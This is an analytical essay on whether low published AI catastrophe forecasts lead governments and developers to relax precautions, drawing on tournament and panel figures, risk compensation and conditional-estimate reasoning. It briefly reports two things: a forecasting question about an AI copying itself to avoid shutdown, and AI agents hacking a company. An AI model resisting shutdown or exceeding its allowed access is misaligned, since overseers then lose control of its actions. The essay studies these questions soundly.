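# Do reassuring AI risk forecasts lead governments and developers to relax precautions?

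## The question and the ideas it rests on

Forecasters, officials and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes publish reassuring forecasts, which put the chance that AI will cause a disaster low. Some give a number, such as a low probability that AI will drive humanity extinct by a certain year, and others use only words, such as a company's announcement that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to build a bomb. A precaution is anything people spend money, time or effort on to make a harm less likely or less severe, such as a law or a safety test before a product goes on sale. The question is whether reassuring forecasts lead governments and AI developers to take fewer precautions, and when that response would be a mistake.

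Writers have already drawn both reassurance and worry from a single forecast. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier contests, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, discusses the results in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). An Irish Times column on the wave of alarm about AI in September 2026 cited the 0.38% and ended by telling readers not to be downbeat. It quoted the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than gloomier panels. An online explainer, *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, rounds the same figure to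 0.4% but says that, although estimates vary widely, "even those at the low end are worryingly high".

Both writers read the number correctly, but how it strikes a reader depends largely on what they compare it with. Scott Alexander had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, nearly ninety times the tournament's 0.38%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he remarked that the results were all pretty low and called this "in some sense" great news. Someone who starts from how small a chance of human extinction ought to be will find the figure less reassuring. When Karger presented the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause (1% from superforecasters and 6% from experts), he said that they "seem very big". *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a post on the blog Wash Park Prophet, accepts the superforecasters' lower figures over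 the experts' and still calls AI turning on humans "a genuine concern".

However, people can find a forecast reassuring without relaxing precautions. The columnist did not ask anyone to drop a safety test. No clear case has surfaced of an official or an AI company citing the 0.38% figure as a reason to drop one, though such a case may exist.

### From a published number to a higher risk

The worry about reassuring forecasts is a causal claim, and it has four steps:

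1. Someone publishes an estimate that a harm is unlikely.
2. Decision-makers believe it.
3. Because they believe it, they take fewer precautions than they would otherwise have taken.
4. The risk rises as a result.

The claim depends on all four. If any one of them fails, the forecast may still be wrong, but it has not raised the risk in this way.

Publishing a risk forecast is easier than getting it to influence policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a public dashboard of AI-generated risk forecasts, cites experts who put the chance of an AI-linked catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by mid-century. The institute hopes that such forecasts will inform debate about how large the risk is and what to do about it, so it at least intends them to reach decision-makers. Many forecasts never reach them. Harford's *The problem with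 P(doom)* (2026) lists small talk, grabbing attention and building a reputation among the purposes of such predictions. A minister may hear a forecast and repeat it in conversation without ever using it to make policy.

It is less certain that people will believe a reassuring forecast. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, said she had been excited to learn what superforecasters thought, because of their record. When their estimates came in below her own, she wanted to give more weight to the experts, which she said made her suspicious of herself. Her reaction suggests that a low estimate can lose credibility simply because it is low. Karger thought policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from a group of strangers, and easier to rely on an analyst who can explain the mechanism. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*,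 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor urge policymakers not to act on such probabilities at all, because no validated method lies behind them. They are mostly concerned with frightening estimates, but a policymaker who took their advice would have to set aside reassuring ones too.

Decision-makers who believe a low risk estimate will not necessarily relax precautions. Several commentators who think AI is unlikely to cause extinction still want more precautions than exist now. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* tells readers to keep saving for retirement, but also calls for regulation because criminals and hostile states already misuse AI. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the extinction scenario as science fiction, but asks for government standards, with independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful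 systems. A single precaution often guards against several harms, so a low estimate for one harm does not weaken the case for guarding against the others.

Even a low estimate may be high enough to justify precautions. In a comment under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for much the same policy, because in either case the sensible aim is to cut the chance by a few orders of magnitude. Karger described a later study with findings that support a similar conclusion. It brought together a worried group, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and a sceptical group, who put it at 0.1%. But for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Rodriguez inferred that both groups had reason to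 take many of the same precautions, though with less urgency for the sceptics. In Karger's account, however, the sceptics were not asked which precautions they would give up.

The last step can also fail, because dropping a precaution raises the risk only if the precaution was reducing it. Some writers believe that certain precautions do harm. The Persuasion essay argues that hampering AI development might deprive people of the tools they need against pandemics, asteroids or famine. A reader of AI Snake Oil responded to a similar claim, that restrictive policies would probably increase the risk of extinction. The reader replied that if nobody can forecast these risks reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions make them worse. That seems right, so this step has to be argued separately for each precaution.

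Véliz, by contrast, told The Irish Times that frightening forecasts increase risk, because fearful people freeze or give power to those who do not deserve it in return for a promise of safety. She offered no measurements. If she is right, a reassuring forecast could both lower risk by calming people and raise it by making them careless, and only evidence about behaviour could show which effect is larger.

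### Complacency, risk compensation and moral hazard

People become less careful for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another. Driving offers an example of each reason.

Complacency means taking fewer precautions than one's own evidence and stakes justify, because the risk feels low. For example, a driver knows that her tyres are bald and that bald tyres slip in the rain, but she puts off replacing them because she has driven on them all winter and nothing has happened. This is an error of judgement by her own standards, because she has the facts, does not want to crash and could afford the tyres. But not everyone who relaxes is complacent. If she fits new tyres and then stops inspecting the tread every week, she takes fewer precautions than before without making a mistake.

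Risk compensation means behaving less carefully because one feels better protected. For example, a driver whose new car has anti-lock brakes might follow the lorry in front more closely than he used to. This may be reasonable, because he arrives sooner and, if he closes the gap only a little, may still be safer than he was with the old brakes. The economist Sam Peltzman and the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed the best-known theories of how much of a safety gain people lose by being less careful.

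Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. A man who rents a car with full damage cover may bounce it over kerbs that he would take gently in his own. He does this because someone else will pay for the damage, not because he underrates the chance of it or feels better protected against it. Véliz sees the same pattern in AI, where the people who bear most of the risk do not make the decisions, and she compares the executives who do with the bankers of 2008. She adds that some of these executives may overrate the protection that their fortunes and bunkers would give them. Such an executive would combine moral hazard with an error of judgement, gambling with other people's lives while underestimating the danger to his own.

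These distinctions affect which evidence bears on AI forecasts. Unlike the brakes on the new car, a published risk figure of 0.38% does not itself protect anyone, because it has no effect on what an AI system can do. Someone who relaxes after reading the figure is responding to information about a danger, not to protection from it, so research on seat belts and helmets applies only by analogy. The analogy is closer when the reassurance concerns a safeguard, for example when a developer announces that its filters block dangerous requests and its customers then stop checking for themselves. Moral hazard can arise without any forecast. A company that would bear only a small share of the loss from a catastrophe has a reason to economise on precautions whether its managers believe the risk is 0.38% or 10%. A more accurate estimate would not change that reason, but making the company liable for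 more of the loss would weaken it.

### Precaution and the risk that remains

To express the causal claim, let *m* be the amount of precaution people take and *r*(*m*) the risk that remains. Usually *r*(*m*) falls as *m* rises. It stays flat if the precaution is useless, and rises if critics of restrictive policies are right that the precaution increases risk.

Take an invented case. A developer is about to release an AI system. With no safety testing, the chance of a serious accident in the first year would be 5%; with half the planned tests it would be 2.5%, and with all of them 1%. If *m* is the share of the planned tests that the developer runs, then *r*(0) = 5%, *r*(0.5) = 2.5% and *r*(1) = 1%. A forecaster who expects the developer to run every test publishes an estimate of 1%. The managers read it, conclude that the system is safe, and cancel half the tests. The risk is now 2.5%. In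 general, if people cut their precautions from *m*₀ to a smaller amount *m*₁, the added risk is

*r*(*m*₁) − *r*(*m*₀),

which here comes to 1.5 percentage points. The forecaster made no mistake in this story. The estimate was correct for the tests that the developer had planned, and it stopped being correct when the managers acted on it. Any single percentage is the value of *r*(*m*) at some particular *m*, and published estimates do not always come with that *m* attached.

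The notation simplifies by putting very different things, such as a week of testing and an act of parliament, on one scale. It also leaves out the money and time precautions take, so the added 1.5 points alone don't show that cancelling the tests was wrong.

### Three roles an estimate can play in a decision

When a government drops a precaution after a forecast of low risk, the forecast may have had little to do with the decision. A minister who scraps a rule requiring safety tests for AI systems might have meant to keep it until she read the forecast, in which case the forecast caused her decision. She might instead have wanted for months to scrap the rule to attract investment, and used the forecast to justify her decision to reporters. Or she might have never seen the forecast, or seen it and not cared, in which case it played no part. If our only evidence is a press release that quotes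 the forecast, we cannot tell whether the forecast changed her mind or helped her justify a decision she made for other reasons.

Numbers are well suited to justifying decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people tend to treat a risk as better established when it has a figure attached than when it is described in words, even if the figure is only a guess. They also hold that officials in a democracy owe the public an explanation for what they do, so officials always have a reason to look for one. They complain that estimates of AI doom "launder vague intuitions and fears" into something that looks like measurement. A low estimate could similarly make a politician's wish to leave an industry alone look as if it were based on measurement.

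Risk estimates seem to have played no part in one decision from September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for slower AI development in the United States and China. President Trump rejected the idea at once. According to GZERO Media, his stated reason was that America might lose its lead over China. The estimate in the news that week was an alarming one, from an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at about 10%. The government therefore did not need a reassuring forecast to turn down a precaution. However, politicians do not always give their real reasons in public.

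Better evidence would show what the decision-maker would have done if the estimate had been different. Karger suggests that anyone whose conclusions rest on the tournament's figures try both 0.3% and 3% and see whether the conclusions change. If our minister would have scrapped the rule at 3% as well, the lower figure did not cause her to do it. Nobody can rerun a cabinet meeting with a different estimate, but an experimenter can show different estimates to people chosen at random and compare what they then support. Such experiments give the cleanest evidence of cause, but the participants are seldom ministers or heads of AI companies.

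Evidence about real decisions has to be historical. Dates help, because a forecast cannot have caused a repeal that officials had drafted before it came out. Internal papers help more, because they can show whether advisers argued over the estimate while the options were still open. If they did, it may well have affected the decision, but an estimate that first appears in the announcement was probably added to justify a choice already made. People who are influenced by estimates should also tighten precautions when the estimated risk rises about as readily as they loosen them when it falls. An official who quotes every low figure and ignores the high ones is using the figures to justify a decision made for other reasons.

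The line between causing a decision and justifying it is not perfectly sharp. Suppose the minister had already made up her mind, but could not have got the repeal through parliament without a respectable number to cite. The forecast did not change her mind, but the rule would have survived without it.

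## What the low published estimates say

### The 2022 tournament

The 0.38% figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on a particular danger, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Over four stages they wrote down probabilities, argued about them in teams and revised them.

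Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but the organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes. For questions about years after 2030, they instead used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and the best guessers scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports some evidence that people who score well this way also forecast the near future well, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades.

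The tournament defined a catastrophe as any event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as any event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction from AI at 0.38%. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%, although only about 30 experts answered, compared with 88 superforecasters. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million.

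Participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by that measure, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. This might mean that better forecasters see less danger, but superforecasters beat the experts at guessing only when they were guessing the views of other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

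The two groups argued for months but barely changed their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views, especially on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. They also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Recruitment may have widened the gap. Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. About half of the experts also dropped out. The experts' 3% may therefore be higher than a typical AI expert's estimate.

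The superforecasters did not treat their low figures as a reason to neglect AI. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters, and both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only once, in a survey after the tournament that asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on prevention.

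### Sceptics and worried experts in 2023

The later study that Karger described took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to find out why people disagreed so much about AI risk, so it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, referred the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. The sceptics' estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused even these small changes.

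Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI, and they had more faith in society's ability to respond.

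Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Still, the sceptics said such demonstrations would move them more than theoretical arguments, so their low estimate depended partly on what AI systems could visibly do in 2023. Many of the sceptics already considered that estimate worryingly high.

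### The 2026 figures

The institute now gets its human forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it has surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew answers from 58 superforecasters, 1,022 members of the public and 277 experts, who included 60 economists, 97 think-tank researchers, computer scientists and people from industry. The experts spend much less time on these questions than the 2023 participants did. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

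The expert estimates for an AI catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, come from LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median for 2100 was 5%. The experts also gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians as 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 in the rapid one.

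That post gives superforecaster and public medians only for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. So superforecasters don't always rate AI risks lower than experts do, and the public doesn't always rate them higher than both groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its dashboard of AI-generated forecasts, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, in September 2026. It uses four of the most capable models, each from a different family. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The dashboard shows the median and updates weekly. At launch, the institute reported a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.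 The models' figures for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). By October, Harford was giving AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%, a considerable change in a few weeks for an event that may be decades away.

The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But a benchmark can only score questions that already have answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested panels of language models as substitutes for panels of human experts. In one comparison, the models' estimates were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' estimates were to each other. This suggests that models can reproduce expert judgement, probably including its mistakes. Models that search the web can also find published human forecasts, so AIRO is not fully independent confirmation of them.

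All the figures below are medians for the same event, an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO's four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

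### Higher estimates from AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers have produced higher figures for outcomes as bad as extinction. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which polls people who publish machine learning research. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a page where people bet on the survey's next result, quotes one of the survey's questions. For this question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. In 2022 the median researcher gave the extremely bad outcome 5%, and 48% of researchers gave it at least 10%.

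Another question in the survey asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was again 5%. The 16.2% that people sometimes quote for this question is the 2023 mean, which a minority of very high answers can pull up.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This measures researchers' support for a precaution, which may not match how likely they think a catastrophe is.

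### Why the numbers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. A researcher who gives 5% to an extremely bad outcome may be thinking of a permanent dictatorship, which the tournament would not count as extinction or even as a catastrophe. Definitions of "catastrophic" vary even more. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody takes extra steps to prevent it. The study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas the tournament's definition requires hundreds of millions of deaths.

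The estimates also depend heavily on the deadline. The superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe is about 200 times higher for 2100 than for 2030, so a newspaper could make the same forecast sound negligible or serious by choosing which year to report. The researchers' question about extremely bad outcomes has no deadline. It is also conditional on the technology arriving, while the tournament's figures include the chance that it does not.

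After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and their median for extinction by 2200 was 3%. That brings them fairly close to the researchers' 5%, but some of the increase may come from the wording. The follow-up question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it, and superforecasters had already put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%.

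The estimates also depend on who is asked. The 2022 tournament's AI experts gave 12% for a catastrophe by 2100, and LEAP's experts gave 5% four years later. LEAP's panel is much larger and includes many economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become calmer. LEAP's survey also closed in June 2026, before it became public in July that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an event Harford calls unsettling.

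### How the answer format moves tiny probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute found by far the largest effect of this type in a survey of 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

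The public's 2% clearly does not measure a settled belief. But the follow-up both changed the answer format and had people read about very rare events first. Readers of the tournament announcement proposed repeating the test with the same examples written as percentages, which would show how much the format alone matters.

An employee of the institute wrote there that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own participants, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but we don't know how much smaller the effect would be. If using the "1 in X" format lowered the superforecasters' figure by even a factor of ten, it would fall from 0.38% to 0.038%.

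Forecasters have trouble with very small numbers in any format. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's plans, explains that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then to overestimate its probability. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between five and eight superforecasters, depending on the question, put the chance of extinction at zero. Taken literally, a forecast of zero means that no future evidence could change the forecaster's mind.

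Even specialists can misread the answers to a complicated question. In one of its reports, the Forecasting Research Institute misinterpreted a question that asked panellists to predict what the panel itself would later conclude. Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss the error. The blogger titotal published a full breakdown of it and talked to the institute, which then corrected the report.

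### How superforecasters have done on AI so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and superforecasters had done badly on the ones about AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across this result and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

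Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones. Superforecasters also expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, they were about as accurate as the experts, and neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change.

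More recent forecasts may have the same problem. In April 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was then 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

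This weakens the low risk estimates, because LEAP's own experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. But it does not show that the worried experts are right. In the 2023 project, the two groups held almost identical views on whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, yet their risk estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The tournament's most accurate short-term forecasters were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the others, so we can't use their record to decide whose risk estimate to trust.

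### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust all of these estimates. Their Normal Tech essay argues that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves" and asks what would persuade a sceptic to accept one. Forecasters can estimate the risk of common events by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires, but AI has never caused the extinction of a species like ours. They can use physical models for some rare events, such as asteroid strikes, but nobody has a comparable model for AI. They therefore have to rely on judgement, which is hard to check because a good record on ordinary events is little evidence of skill at predicting unprecedented ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the forecasting project LEAP.

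The tournament's results support much of this. Accuracy on short-term questions did not predict people's views on long-term risk, months of discussion did not bring the groups to agreement, and a new answer format changed the public's estimate by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that a 10% chance of doom was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

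Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that the numbers are useless for policy is harder to accept. A government that ignores every estimate still has to decide how much to spend on AI safety, and its decision will reflect someone's guess about the danger. They observe that governments must set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions. That seems sensible, but only because an invasion is so unlikely, and no validated method supports that judgement either. The objection is also weaker against forecasts of smaller harms. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses of life or money, and that we might learn something about the larger risks from them.

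The argument against citing 10% to pass a law applies equally to citing 0.38% to repeal one. Doubt about a low estimate can also raise the risk that a cautious reader should assume. Suppose she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.38%, ten times lower or ten times higher. The average is about 1.4%, nearly four times the published number, because the highest figure raises the average far more than the lowest reduces it. Her doubts would make the risk seem lower only if she were fairly sure that the forecasters' estimate was too high.

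## Estimates that already count on precautions

Many risk estimates hold only under certain conditions, and often one of them is that people keep taking precautions. A decision-maker may be right to believe a low *r*(*m*), the risk that remains with precautions *m* in place, but it is a mistake to cite it as a reason to cut *m*, much like stopping a blood-pressure drug because the latest reading was normal.

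The managers who cancelled half their safety tests made this mistake when they relied on an estimate that assumed all the tests would be run. They needed an estimate of the risk after the cut. Cutting a precaution is sometimes harmless, but people can't tell that from a low estimate made with the precaution in place.

### Voting rights and climate change

The best-known statement of the error comes from American election law. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain places with a history of racial discrimination, many of them in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that selected those places. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that much had improved. In Mississippi, for example, 6.7% of eligible Black citizens were registered to vote in 1965 and 76.1% in 2004.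 Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in her dissent that dropping a rule that was still working was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

Roberts agreed that the Act had caused much of the improvement, but held that Congress could not keep treating states differently on the basis of decades-old data. Ginsburg cited more recent evidence that the Justice Department had blocked more than 700 proposed changes as discriminatory between 1982 and 2006. Unlike registration rates, which were measured while the rule was in force, the blocked proposals showed what some officials would have done without it, so they were more relevant to what would happen if the rule ended.

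Within hours of the decision, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had refused to approve the year before. The effect on turnout is less clear. *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, by the political scientists Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White, found no widening of the gap between Black and white turnout in the affected places soon after the ruling. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for voting rights, reported in 2024 that the gap had since grown faster there than in comparable places. People may have partly made up for the lost protection at first, for instance by working harder to get voters to the polls.

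Climate projections raise the same problem. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. The lower figure depends on governments keeping their current policies, so it isn't evidence that those policies are unnecessary.

In October 2025 Bill Gates published a memo arguing that climate change "will not lead to humanity's demise" and that more attention should go to health and poverty. He noted that projected emissions had fallen by more than 40% in ten years and credited the drop to innovation, which he wanted to continue. President Trump responded that he had won the war on the "Climate Change Hoax" and that Gates had admitted he was completely wrong. Gates said that Trump had misread him.

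Trump's reaction is a poor example of a forecast changing someone's mind, because he had called climate change a hoax for years. A July 2025 report from the US Department of Energy, which criticised scientists' use of extreme emissions scenarios, is also a poor example. The Environmental Protection Agency cited it when proposing to repeal the legal finding behind federal limits on greenhouse gases, but Trump had already ordered a review of that finding in January.

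Some people who cite the lower projections are not making the conditional-estimate error. The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that the most extreme scenario had never been a likely outcome, partly because it required an implausible expansion of coal. Any part of the drop that came from correcting projections that were too high means the danger is smaller than people had thought, while any part that came from policies making clean energy cheaper is evidence that those policies worked.

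### What the low AI forecasts count on

The tournament's participants explained their forecasts in teams, and some of the low forecasts counted on precautions. In one team's summary, quoted by Hadshar, the optimists expected regulation and control to develop if AI became a risk. Another team reported the view that "a human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI". Members of a third team expected people to recognise the dangers and so prevent many of the imagined disasters, and to keep AI from having sole control of nuclear weapons. Others counted on AI safety research, or on the armed forces of several countries trying to stop an AI that was preparing to kill everyone.

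Participants also made arguments that had nothing to do with precautions. Some doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and many thought an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places. The superforecasters' 0.38% includes some credit for future precautions, but nobody asked participants how much each argument lowered their estimate, so we can't say whether the figure would be 0.4% or 4% without those precautions.

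The 2023 project with 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts provides better evidence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports how participants would change their estimates if various things happened by 2030. If a question about AI regulation resolved "yes", all 11 worried experts and six of the sceptics would think an AI catastrophe less likely. The other five sceptics would not change their estimates. Judged by their own beliefs, those five could cite their low estimates against that regulation without making the conditional-estimate error, because they did not expect it to affect the risk. The counts show only the direction of each change, so a sceptic who would lower an estimate slightly counts the same as a worried expert who would halve one.

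At least one sceptic gave a low estimate without much faith in safeguards. In a recorded call, a participant whom the researchers call Blake said that existing safeguards did not look sufficient and that he did not know whether people would invent better ones in time. He still put the risk at about one in a thousand. His partner in the call, a worried participant called Wesley, could not reconcile those views. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for the many possible outcomes that nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why nearly all of those outcomes should be good.

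Some of the higher estimates also depend on precautions. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them gave policy responses as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public concern had made a slowdown in AI research seem more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after deciding that at least the European Union and the United States would probably adopt regulation that meaningfully reduced the risk. An American official who opposed regulation because that 18% seemed to show the danger was receding would be undermining one of the reasons the forecast fell.

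### Expert estimates with and without further mitigation

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts mentioned earlier, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked directly about precautions. The team, which included researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years.

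They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts put 18 risks above 10% under business as usual, and five under pragmatic mitigations. The table gives the average estimates for some of the most serious risks.

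| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave the 7% in the right-hand column on the assumption that governments and companies would address competition between AI developers. Their figure if nothing is done is 16.6%. Someone who saw only the lower figure might conclude that this competition was not a great worry and that governments could leave it alone.

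Even that figure assumes some precautions, because business as usual includes everything that developers and governments were already doing in late 2025. The study therefore has no estimate of the risk if they do less. Neither scenario covers a government repealing an existing safety rule, for example, and the experts' answers suggest only that the risk would then probably be higher than under business as usual.

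The size of the differences is uncertain. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The fall from 18 risks to five also depends on the threshold chosen. The estimate for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones fell to 9%, just below the threshold, while all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The experts specialise in AI risk and do not have forecasting records, so their absolute figures may be too high. The comparison between scenarios could still hold if the experts overestimated both by a similar factor, but not if they overestimated how much mitigation helps.

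### When a forecast changes the risk

So far the forecaster has assumed some level of precaution and other people have ignored the assumption. A careful forecaster might try to get round this by predicting how people will react to the forecast itself. Write *F* for the published forecast and *m*(*F*) for the precautions people take after reading it. The true risk is then *r*(*m*(*F*)), and the forecast is right only if

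*F* = *r*(*m*(*F*)).

A forecast that meets this condition is self-consistent: people read it, react to it, and their reaction makes it true.

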